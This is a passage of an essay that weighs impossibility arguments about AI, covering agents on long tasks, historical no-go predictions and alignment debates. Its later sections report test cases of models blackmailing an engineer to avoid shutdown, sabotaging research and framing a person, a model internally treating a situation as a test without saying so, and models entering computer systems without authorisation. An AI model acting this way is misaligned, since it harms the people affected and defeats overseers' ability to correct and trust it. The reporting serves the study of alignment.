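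In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord found that a constant hazard rate fitted METR's early data on how success falls as tasks get longer. Under a constant hazard rate, an agent has the same chance of failing in each successive minute of a task, measured by the time a person would take to do it. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks should therefore complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Ord noted that people's success seemed to fall more slowly, perhaps because they are better at correcting their mistakes.

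METR's later figures make it possible to check this. The last column gives the 80% horizon that would follow from the 50% horizon if the hazard rate were constant.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes |
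| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 14.5 hours | About 1 hour | About 4.7 hours |

METR revised its tasks before the last measurement, so that row is not strictly comparable with the others. The measurement is also very uncertain, with a range of 6 to 98 hours for the 50% horizon, because few of METR's tasks were still hard enough to test the model. Leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

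The prediction was close for the oldest model in the table but much too high for the newer ones. A likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A model fails some short tasks nearly every time and easily completes some very long ones. If so, length matters less than the compounding argument implies, but that does little to help someone who needs dependable work. Between February and November 2025, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon less than doubled.

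### Thirteen million lines

The most impressive long task so far is Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days in August 2026. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof has 29,511 intermediate theorems, and Anthropic reports that the agents produced about six billion tokens.

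By LeCun's formula, the chance of getting through six billion tokens would be practically zero even if only one token in a million was a fatal error. The agents made many mistakes, but none of them ended the project. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes several. On the last day, an agent reviewing a lemma (a minor theorem used to prove a larger one) approved it after arguing that a certain case was fine. Before anyone had tried to prove the lemma, another agent calculated that case and found the lemma was false.

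The agents wrote in Lean, a language with its own proof checker, so a mistake in a proof wasted time but could not spread to the theorems that depended on it. If nobody had checked the theorems and each had a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all 29,511 were right would have been less than one in a trillion. After the run, Anthropic's team recompiled the whole proof, checked it with a second, independently written program, and used another tool to confirm that it proved the intended statement.

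A checker was not enough by itself. Claude's first attempts also used Lean, but the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform that kept a shared map of which theorems they had proved and which they still needed. With this map, no agent had to remember the whole project.

Human mathematicians depend on correction too. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. About two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles spent a year repairing, partly with his former student Richard Taylor.

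### Tasks without a cheap check

Ordinary research is harder to check than a formal proof. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates also varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

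These rates are much lower than METR's horizons would lead us to expect. One probable reason is that METR chooses tasks with clear instructions and definite scoring, whereas a researcher's request may leave out something important. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) presents this as a new limit in principle, arguing that every task has a reliability ceiling that depends on how much the available context reveals about the desired output, and that producing the output token by token lowers the ceiling further. If someone asks for "a short summary" and has a particular length in mind, no model can reliably guess it. But Majumdar accepts that more context can close part of the gap, and an agent can often get that context by asking. The limit also matters little when the instructions settle what counts as correct, as they did for Fermat's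 Last Theorem.

Repeating a task is another way to deal with errors, but it works only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' reliability has lagged behind their accuracy, so agents still need such checking. An agent that succeeds on three runs out of five is useful to a programmer whose tests pick out the good runs, but much less useful to a manager who receives five different market forecasts and has to wait a year to find out which was right.

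LeCun's argument has not held up as a prediction that language models must fail at long tasks. In his 2024 slides, he listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things such models were not good at. Models that still write one token at a time now do all of them. He could reply that reasoning models and teams of agents amount to the major redesign he asked for, but in the 2024 interview he expected successful systems to have a blueprint "extremely different" from that of auto-regressive models, which these systems do not have.

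A narrower form of the argument holds for long tasks in which nobody notices the errors. Suppose an agent keeps a company's accounts and has a 2% chance each month of misclassifying a payment in a way that leaves the totals unchanged. The chance that the books are still right is 78% after a year and 30% after five years. An annual audit would stop most of these errors from building up, but only if the auditor can recognise them. If the auditor is a second copy of the same model, it might misclassify the payment in the same way.

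## What does the past record say about a new impossibility argument?

Researchers will keep publishing arguments that AI can never do something, and few readers can check the mathematics or predict how the engineering will develop. How earlier arguments turned out might help them judge a new one. The table lists sixteen, each with the linking premise on which its conclusion about real machines depends. It omits arguments that make no prediction, such as Asaro's moral case against autonomous weapons, and some that closely resemble those listed.

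| Argument | Year | What it predicted | Premise it depended on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas | 1959 | No machine will match a human mathematician | A computer behaves like a reasoner that never makes mistakes | Overtaken |
| Bar-Hillel | 1960 | Machines will never translate as well as qualified people | People must write down everything a translator needs to know | Overtaken |
| Dreyfus | 1965 | Digital computers are near the limit of what they can do | A computer needs explicit rules for each task | Stands in a narrower form |
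| De Millo and colleagues | 1979 | Nobody will verify a program large enough for real work | People must read a proof before they can trust it | Overtaken |
| Cohen | 1984 | No program will ever identify all viruses without error | Virus writers can run the detector too | Stands |
| Parnas | 1985 | Nobody could justifiably trust the "Star Wars" software | Only realistic tests, followed by repairs, can justify trust | Untested |
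| Smith | 1985 | A proof cannot show that a program suits the world it works in | The specification depends on a simplified model of the world | Stands |
| Winograd and Flores | 1986 | Computers will fail on sentences that need a shared background | Only a being with human needs and habits can use that background | Overtaken |
| Borning | 1987 | Nobody could be confident enough to launch missiles on a computer's warning | Only a test in a real crisis can justify confidence | Untested |
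| Fetzer | 1988 | No proof can guarantee what a running program will do | Only certainty counts as a guarantee | Stands in a narrower form |
| Littlewood and Strigini | 1993 | Nobody can show, before very long use, that complex software fails less than once in a billion hours | Only a long run without failures can justify such a figure | Stands |
| "No free lunch", as many practitioners read it | 1996 | Each kind of problem needs its own learning method | Our world resembles a random draw from all possible worlds | Stands in a narrower form |
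| Human Rights Watch | 2012 | Robots will never tell civilians from combatants as well as soldiers do | Understanding people's intentions requires emotions | Untested |
| Alfonseca and colleagues | 2021 | Nobody can contain a superintelligence | Containment requires a perfect detector of harm | Untested |
| LeCun | 2023 | Language models must fail at long tasks | Nothing corrects errors along the way | Stands in a narrower form |
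| Xu and colleagues | 2024 | Nobody can eliminate hallucination | A good model must be right in every conceivable world | Stands in a narrower form |

Three of the arguments stand and five stand in a narrower form. Events have overtaken four, and four are untested.

### Which features go with success?

Some of these arguments ruled out only perfection. Cohen ruled out a perfect virus detector, Fetzer a perfect guarantee, and Xu and colleagues a model that never hallucinates. Cohen's claim still holds, and so do the other two if no larger conclusions are drawn from them. The four overtaken arguments were all predictions of failure at something useful, such as translating a document or verifying a real program. Predicting that a machine will never be perfect is safe, because almost nothing complicated is, but it is little help in deciding whether to use the machine.

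A premise about technique is a better warning sign that an argument will fail. Bar-Hillel assumed that people would have to write down what a translator knows, De Millo and colleagues assumed that people would have to read the proofs, and LeCun assumed that nothing would correct a model's mistakes as it worked. In each case engineers found another way to do the job. The arguments that stand do not depend on how anyone builds the machine. Littlewood and Strigini's arithmetic, for example, is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the software. But an argument that covers every technique can still fail. Lucas's argument applied to all possible machines, and it failed because it assumed that they would never make a mistake.

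Authors often make such an assumption without noticing. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, saw much the same difficulties but concluded in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which no single part had a simple job and groups of parts did the work together. Neural networks fit that description fairly well, although they turned out to run on ordinary digital computers.

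Experts can also miss a hidden premise in a theorem they know well. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, gives an example from particle physics. In the 1960s physicists wanted to combine the symmetries of space and time with the symmetries that relate one kind of particle to another. Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved in 1967, from five stated conditions, that only a trivial combination was possible, and most physicists gave up. By 1974 three groups had found nontrivial combinations, now called supersymmetries. The theorem also relied on an unlisted assumption that symmetries obey a certain kind of algebra, and the three groups had used a more general kind. None of them was trying to get around the theorem, and their first papers did not mention it. Experiments have not found supersymmetry in nature, but the theorem had seemed to rule it out even in theory. Hossenfelder (2010), in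 *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, argues that nobody can settle what is ultimately possible in physics.

Six of the sixteen arguments concern what people can know about a machine: those of De Millo and colleagues, Parnas, Smith, Borning, Fetzer, and Littlewood and Strigini. Later events have gone against one of these six and three of the other ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Butler and Finelli provide a better comparison because they made both kinds of claim. Their 1993 claim about what testing could show has held, but their prediction of more frequent disasters has not. Claims about what people can know are also harder to refute, because a machine's later success does not settle them.

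The table does not show that people who say what would prove them wrong are right more often. Bar-Hillel named a sentence that he said no program would ever interpret correctly, and he was wrong. Human Rights Watch did not say how accurate a robot would have to be, and nobody has refuted it. That vagueness makes its prediction harder to refute but no more likely to be true. Littlewood and Strigini made a definite claim that has lasted. Finding another trustworthy way to establish such a low failure rate for complex software would refute it, and nobody has done so in more than thirty years.

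A new argument therefore deserves more weight if it applies to any method engineers might use. Even then, it counts only against the level of reliability it rules out, which is often just perfect reliability.

### Atomic energy and perpetual motion

Two famous predictions from physics fit this pattern. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a scientific meeting that hopes of getting power from atoms were "moonshine". He had a good reason, according to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986). Researchers in his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released a great deal of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than it produced.

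This argument was sound for protons, which nuclei repel because both have a positive charge. It didn't apply to neutrons, which have no charge and which James Chadwick had discovered in the same laboratory the year before. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium, and the first nuclear reactor ran in December 1942.

Rutherford had earlier given a more general argument. He told a friend not to worry about atomic disintegration, because "if it had been feasible it should have happened long ago". But in 1972 French scientists discovered that uranium deposits in Gabon had sustained a nuclear chain reaction about two billion years earlier.

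The optimists of 1933 had no better case than Rutherford. The physicist Leo Szilard later said that Rutherford's remark had set him thinking about a chain reaction, in which each neutron that enters a nucleus releases more neutrons. But Szilard knew of no element that would behave this way, and the patent he applied for in 1934 relied mainly on reactions in beryllium that would not have worked.

The prediction that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine has held. Inventors have proposed such machines since the Middle Ages, long before physicists had a theory that ruled them out. The laws of thermodynamics apply equally to wheels, magnets and batteries, so changing the technique does not help. An American inventor was still seeking a patent for one in the 1980s, and an appeals court ruled against him in 1989.

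### How far can the record be trusted?

The sixteen cases are too few, and weren't chosen at random, so their success rate can't be used to estimate the chance that a new argument is right. Four of the arguments are untested. Of the other twelve, three (25%) stand in full and five more stand in a narrower form, for a total of eight (67%).

The verdicts also depend on how people word the claim. In the version of Rutherford's remark that Badash and colleagues quote, he limited it to "the means at present at our disposal", which makes it true. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, quotes reports in *The Times* and *Nature* without that limit, which make him sound much more wrong. It also describes the historian John Jenkin's view that Rutherford knew neutrons might work and played down the prospect because he feared a new weapon, which would mean he did not believe his own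 prediction.

Physicists have disagreed for decades about what John von Neumann's 1932 proof established. It seemed to prove that nobody could complete quantum mechanics with hidden variables, unobserved facts that settle the result of each measurement in advance. Dardashti recounts that Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that von Neumann had assumed what he set out to prove, but two physicists who did not know of her objection still called the proof "rather decisive" in 1963. In 1966 John Bell showed that the proof did not justify von Neumann's conclusion, and he later called it "foolish". Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, replied that Bell had misunderstood von Neumann's claim.

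Bell remarked in 1982 that "what is proved by impossibility proofs is lack of imagination", as quoted by Today in Science History. The remark fits his view of von Neumann, but Bell is best known for his own impossibility proof, which has held since 1964.

People also remember spectacular mistakes better than correct predictions that nothing would happen. In *Overconfident Pessimism*, an earlier blog post, Muehlhauser cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years and then flew two years later. A reader asked how he could call people overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true. Muehlhauser withdrew his claim that the scientists he knew were overconfident, but maintained that people contradict themselves if they say they know little about the future but are sure that a technology is more than fifty years away.

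*Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, asks for pessimistic predictions that turned out wrong although the evidence at the time favoured them. The opening post offers only two. One was Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Sun was about 60 million years old, which he made before anyone knew about the nuclear reactions that heat it. The other was Enrico Fermi's estimate that the chance of a nuclear chain reaction was only 10%. Fermi may have been reasonable, because the practical routes to a bomb seem to have depended on natural uranium happening to contain a little of the isotope uranium-235.

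The examples readers suggested varied in quality. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody would ever learn what stars are made of. Readers called this a blunder because chemists were already identifying substances by the light they gave off. Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, is a better example. Physicists had predicted from theory that such a crystal would be unstable, but Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated one in 2004. The theory turned out to be correct for infinitely large sheets, and loose graphene does tend to roll up, so people usually mount it on a backing. By the table's standards, the prediction holds in a narrower form.

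One reader added that most attempted breakthroughs fail for reasons nobody can foresee. A pessimist with no special knowledge of a project will therefore usually be right about it. This is a reason to doubt that a particular project will succeed, but not to doubt that any ever will.

Some of the sixteen arguments in the table also overlap, so they are weaker evidence than sixteen independent cases would be. The predictions of Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus, and Winograd and Flores all failed because neural networks succeeded. Cohen, Alfonseca and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all adapted Turing's proof. Parnas and Borning made nearly the same point about two systems for nuclear war, and Smith and Fetzer both began with the gap between what is proved about a program and what happens in the world. Counting each group once leaves ten cases.

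The four untested arguments all concern machines whose failure could kill people, in some cases millions, so they are not a random selection either. Governments may have decided not to build some of these machines partly because of such arguments. The record therefore comes mostly from tasks such as translation and chess, where people could fail without serious harm and try again.

### People who said success was near

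Optimists have a poor record too. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, predicted that ten men would make "a significant advance" in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions or improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues think this would have seemed the most reliable forecast available at the time, because it came from leading experts who had divided the problem sensibly into parts. Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, was much closer to the truth about the next few decades.

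In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty. Other notorious forecasts look less foolish in context. In 1960 Simon said machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep many jobs. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Muehlhauser notes that Minsky denied saying so and that the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, while 42% thought they would take more than 50.

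In the 1980s, people were optimistic about expert systems, programs built from specialists' rules. One that configured orders for a computer manufacturer saved an estimated $40 million a year, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In 1984, senior researchers warned that expectations were too high and that they feared a collapse, which they called an "AI winter" and which came a few years later.

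Technology companies and carmakers were also too optimistic about self-driving cars. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016 Ford promised cars without steering wheels by 2021, and Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017. Ford gave up its project in 2022, and Musk's deadline passed without the drive. Google's project, which became Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public, but not until 2020 and at first only around Phoenix.

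Counting failed predictions makes the pessimists look better than they were, because a prediction of "never" fails only when somebody succeeds, while a forecast with a date fails if nobody has succeeded by then. Simon and Brin correctly predicted that machines could do the job but got the timing wrong.

Expertise does not seem to help much in predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 such predictions made between 1950 and 2012. Experts' predictions were about as scattered as everyone else's, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years. More than a third of the predictions put the date 15 to 25 years after they were made. Forecasters improve when they soon learn whether they were right, but people predicting human-level AI don't get that feedback. The sample is small and unrepresentative, though. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts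 in a version of the collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists, and people whom one writer had interviewed.

Armstrong and colleagues also distinguished problems that need only hard work from those that need a new idea. Managers can often estimate how long the hard work will take, but nobody can say when a new idea will come. Their example of a problem that needs a new idea was the Riemann hypothesis, still unsolved when they wrote in 2014. Both optimists and pessimists tended to judge AI by the methods they knew. Simon expected the methods of the 1950s to go much further than they did, and Dreyfus saw that they would stall, but neither foresaw neural networks that learn from much of the text on the internet.

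## How much weight do such arguments deserve in debates about aligning AI?

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Some argue that nobody will achieve this for a system much more capable than humans. Others argue that AI will never work well enough to be a serious danger, in which case alignment hardly matters. Few readers can find the flaw in such an argument, if it has one, but they still have to decide how much weight to give it.

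### Allowing for a hidden flaw

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an argument gives the chance of an outcome only on the assumption that the argument itself is sound. The overall chance must also include the case in which it is flawed:

P(success) = P(success if sound) × P(sound) + P(success if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument implies that alignment has a 1% chance of success. A reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed, and that alignment has a 50% chance of success if the argument is flawed. The overall chance is then 0.01 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3, or about 16%. Nearly all of that comes from the second term, so the result depends more on the reader's two rough guesses than on the argument's 1%.

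| Chance that the argument is flawed | If success is then 10% likely | If success is then 50% likely | If success is then 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9% | 5.9% | 9.9% |
| 30% | 3.7% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 25.5% | 45.5% |

The chance of success if the argument is flawed is harder to guess. Refuting an argument that success is impossible does not make success likely, so a reader who finds a flaw should go back to the other evidence. Someone with other reasons to think alignment very hard might use 10%, which gives an overall chance of success of about 4%.

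The same rule also weakens arguments for safety. If a developer argues that a new system is 99% likely to be safe, applying the guesses of 30% and 50% lowers that to about 84% and raises the chance of harm from 1% to 16%.

Ord and colleagues were mainly concerned with safety arguments of this kind. One of their cases is a 1999 study of whether a particle collider in New York State could turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter. The study put the chance below two in a billion for each year of operation, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the risk the study calculated.

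The study was flawed because it relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, and nobody could have observed the opposite. Two researchers noticed this only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, below one in a trillion a year, so a flaw in an argument doesn't always mean that its conclusion is wrong.

An argument can go wrong in its theory, in its calculations, or in the model that applies the theory to a particular case. The designers of an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 understood the physics but left one form of lithium out of their model of the explosion. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. In an impossibility argument about AI, the counterpart of the model is the premise that the theorem applies to real machines. Suppose a reader is 99.9% sure of the theorem's proof, 99% sure of the theory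 behind it and 70% sure of that premise. The argument then has about a 69% chance of being sound, and having a computer check the proof would barely change that.

A second argument for the same conclusion helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a 30% chance of being flawed, there is a 9% chance that both are, and the overall chance of success in the example falls from 16% to about 5%. But arguments that share a linking premise can all fail together, and several of those based on Turing's proof share one.

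### If nobody can prove that an AI is aligned

Roman Yampolskiy and others argue from undecidability theorems that nobody can prove an advanced AI safe, and conclude that nobody can make it safe. This conclusion assumes that only provable safety counts, but a system can have a property that nobody is able to prove. Airliners are safe, for example, though nobody has proved it. An AI could likewise be aligned without a proof, so the theorems cannot show that alignment will fail.

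This reply does not refute the narrower claim that, without a proof, people have to rely on weaker evidence, which may not be enough when a failure could be catastrophic.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) accepts that concern and proposes building systems that do come with a proof. It argues that AI will soon be at least as safety-critical as systems that already have to meet strict standards, so above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that a system is safe, with evidence that justifies high confidence.

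The method has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification sets out which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, and the specification would give a safe range. The verifier would prove that the AI's doses never take blood sugar outside that range, or that the probability of this is below a set limit.

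Critics doubt that anyone could write the first two parts for a general-purpose AI. In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs are about symbols, and that the threats people fear most, such as an engineered virus, involve too much biology for anyone to model precisely. Brian Cantwell Smith made the same point about ordinary programs in 1985. Supporters can reply that a world model may be cautious instead of complete. For example, a model of the insulin pump could assume the worst plausible response to each dose.

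A risk estimate based on a proof should include the chance that the proof's world model omits something important. Suppose the proof puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance of such an omission, and a 10% chance of disaster if there is one. The overall chance of disaster is then about one in a thousand, a million times higher than the proof's figure.

AI systems now write proofs that would have taken people decades, so the verifier is no longer the main obstacle. The proposal is promising for pumps, power stations and other machines whose surroundings engineers can describe. It is much less promising for an assistant that talks to millions of people, because nobody has a mathematical model of how those people will use what it tells them. But the demand that developers show their systems are safe doesn't depend on this method, because a regulator could accept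 other kinds of evidence.

### One attempt and no rehearsal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people will get only one real attempt at aligning a superhuman AI. While a system is too weak to overpower humanity, its developers can survive its failures and learn from them. Once a system is strong enough, a failure could kill everyone. Developers therefore have to work out their methods on weak systems, but those methods must then work on a strong one, in conditions that nobody can safely create beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe that nobody can repair in flight.

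Parnas argued in much the same way about missile defence software, but he concluded only that nobody could justifiably trust it. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the attempt to align superhuman AI will fail, which requires the further premise that methods developed on weak systems will almost certainly fail on a strong one. Their reasons are that developers train modern AI systems without designing their goals directly and have little understanding of what the training has produced. But this premise is about present techniques, and premises of that kind have often gone out of date. Yudkowsky and Soares would partly agree, because they think people could solve alignment with enough time, and they want to halt the development of superhuman AI until then.

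The comparison with missile defence is also imperfect because the Soviet Union was certain to try to defeat the shield, whereas a superhuman AI would try to defeat its safeguards only if it had the wrong aims. If its training had gone well, the first attempt would be more like landing a rover on Mars, which engineers managed without a full rehearsal. The lack of a rehearsal therefore doesn't settle whether the attempt would fail, but it does mean that the developers might not know whether the AI had the wrong aims.

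The usual reply is that developers release a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and correct their methods as they go. Waymo built up its evidence this way, starting with small fleets and safety drivers. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that there will still be a first system that could succeed in taking over, however small the steps between systems. A system's good behaviour when it had no chance of taking over may be weak evidence of how it would behave if it had a good chance.

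Gradual deployment clearly helps if the last safe system closely resembles the first dangerous one. Suppose developers have aligned 20 models in a row and have no other evidence about the next one. The rule that gave a team with ten successes a 92% chance of another gives these developers about 95%. But the remaining 5% chance of failure is far too high if a failure could kill everyone, and the calculation assumes that the next model is no different in kind.

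Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, describes how developers might cross this gap. He calls a situation a "dangerous input" if an AI could really succeed in going rogue there. Developers would first get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs and make sure it was not pretending to be aligned. They would then study how its behaviour generalises from some safe inputs to others, until they could justifiably predict what it would do on dangerous ones. Their instructions for the dangerous inputs would also have to rule out going rogue. This science of generalisation would take the place of a trial run on dangerous inputs. Carlsmith does not show that such a science is possible, but he identifies what people would have to learn, and experiments can already test parts of his plan.

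People can worry about this step and still think well of present models. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025).

### Does good behaviour carry over?

Carlsmith's plan would be hopeless if a model's behaviour in one situation were no guide to its behaviour in another. In Scientific American in January 2025, the philosopher Marcus Arvan came close to saying that it is no guide. He argued that a language model will encounter vastly more situations than anyone can test, and that a model that has learned a harmful version of its goals may behave exactly like a safe one in every test. He concluded that people cannot know whether a model is aligned until it misbehaves.

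This argument is sound if knowing means being certain. But it shows that tests are useless only if they reveal nothing about situations they don't include. If that were true, an airline couldn't use a simulator to learn anything about how a pilot would fly a real plane. Researchers can check whether it is true of a model by training the model on one kind of situation and measuring what it does in another.

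Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Earlier tests had put models in fictional dilemmas, and some models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues trained copies of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on different sets of examples and measured how often each copy misbehaved in three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

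| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | None | 22% |
| An AI resists temptations like those in the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

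In the last set of examples, the AI only gave advice and was never in a dilemma itself. Training on these examples worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests. The copy trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

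In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. These results refute the claim that good behaviour never carries over to unfamiliar situations.

They also show how tests can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model without that training. The blackmail test alone would have made Sonnet 4.5 look much better aligned than it was. Kutasov and colleagues warn that even a score of zero on their present tests does not guarantee safety elsewhere.

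Other experiments from 2026 support both sides. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on earlier. Developers can use this to improve a model, but it also means that alignment training alone does not determine how a model will behave in new situations.

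In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to correct ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten faults already had good tests, and a superhuman system might have faults that nobody has thought to test for.

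Anthropic's Jack Lindsey was less encouraging in December, when he remarked that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". But his remark is consistent with the results from May, which showed only that some methods generalize well. It also reflects experience with newer Anthropic models than the one used in the table's experiments.

Tests become less informative if a model can detect that it is being tested. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a second model's internal calculations in words and a third to reconstruct the calculations from the description. A description that allows an accurate reconstruction must contain much of the original information. When they used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which its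 internal calculations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

Developers also read the reasoning that models write down, but this may reveal less in the future. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. His team is therefore concentrating on methods that inspect models' internal calculations directly. Such methods weaken Arvan's argument, because two models that behave identically in every test may still differ internally. But the methods are new, and a description of a model's thoughts can be wrong.

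### Too unreliable to be dangerous?

Some people conclude from AI's mistakes that a system which can't be trusted to book a flight is unlikely to threaten humanity. Yann LeCun came close to this view in October 2024, when he told the Wall Street Journal that fears of AI endangering humanity were "complete B.S." and that the leading models were less intelligent than a cat. He wasn't describing all future machines, since he expected different designs to eventually produce much more capable AI.

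The reassuring argument assumes that a system must be reliable to do great harm, which is true of some kinds of harm. A secret plan with 1,000 steps would almost certainly fail if each step had a 1% chance of ruining it and no mistake could be corrected. But an attacker who can try again needs only one success. An AI system with a 1% chance of breaking into a computer network on each attempt has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts. Unreliable systems can also cause harm by accident.

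Events in 2026 showed that models can already take unauthorised actions in the real world. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems without permission. The models were being tested for hacking ability without their usual safeguards, and they could reach the internet because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took a series of unauthorised actions online.

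Anthropic blamed poor security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were capable enough to get into the systems but not reliable enough to stay within their instructions. The incidents were far from a catastrophe, but they refute the general claim that unreliability makes AI safe. Extending that claim to all future AI is no better supported, because it assumes AI will stay unreliable at long tasks, and agents have already completed many of the tasks that such arguments ruled out.

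### What each mistake costs

People who dismiss a sound impossibility argument may waste years, as the inventors of perpetual motion machines did, and people who accept an unsound one may give up work that would have succeeded. If everyone had believed in 1979 that nobody could verify real programs, there would be no verified compilers today. How much harm each mistake does depends on whether the decision is to do research or to switch on a machine.

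Suppose a research programme costs $100 million and success would be worth $10 billion. The expected benefit equals the cost at a 1% chance of success and is 16 times the cost at 16%. A small doubt about an impossibility argument is therefore enough to justify a lot of research. But if a failure could kill millions of people, a 16% chance that a system is aligned is a very strong reason not to switch it on. The same estimate can support both funding alignment research and forbidding the launch of a system that depends on that research succeeding.

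Giving up on alignment research would be especially harmful if companies kept building more powerful systems anyway, because those systems would have fewer safeguards. Someone convinced that alignment is impossible has a good reason to oppose building superhuman AI, but a much weaker reason to oppose research that might make it safer if others build it.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that a warning needs less evidence to be worth acting on when the possible harm is enormous. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after its launch in January 1986, killing seven people. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers had warned the night before that the cold could damage the seals in its rockets. One objection is that nobody has objective figures for the risk from AI. The paper replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials either, and that people often have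 to act on experts' rough judgements because doing nothing is also a choice.

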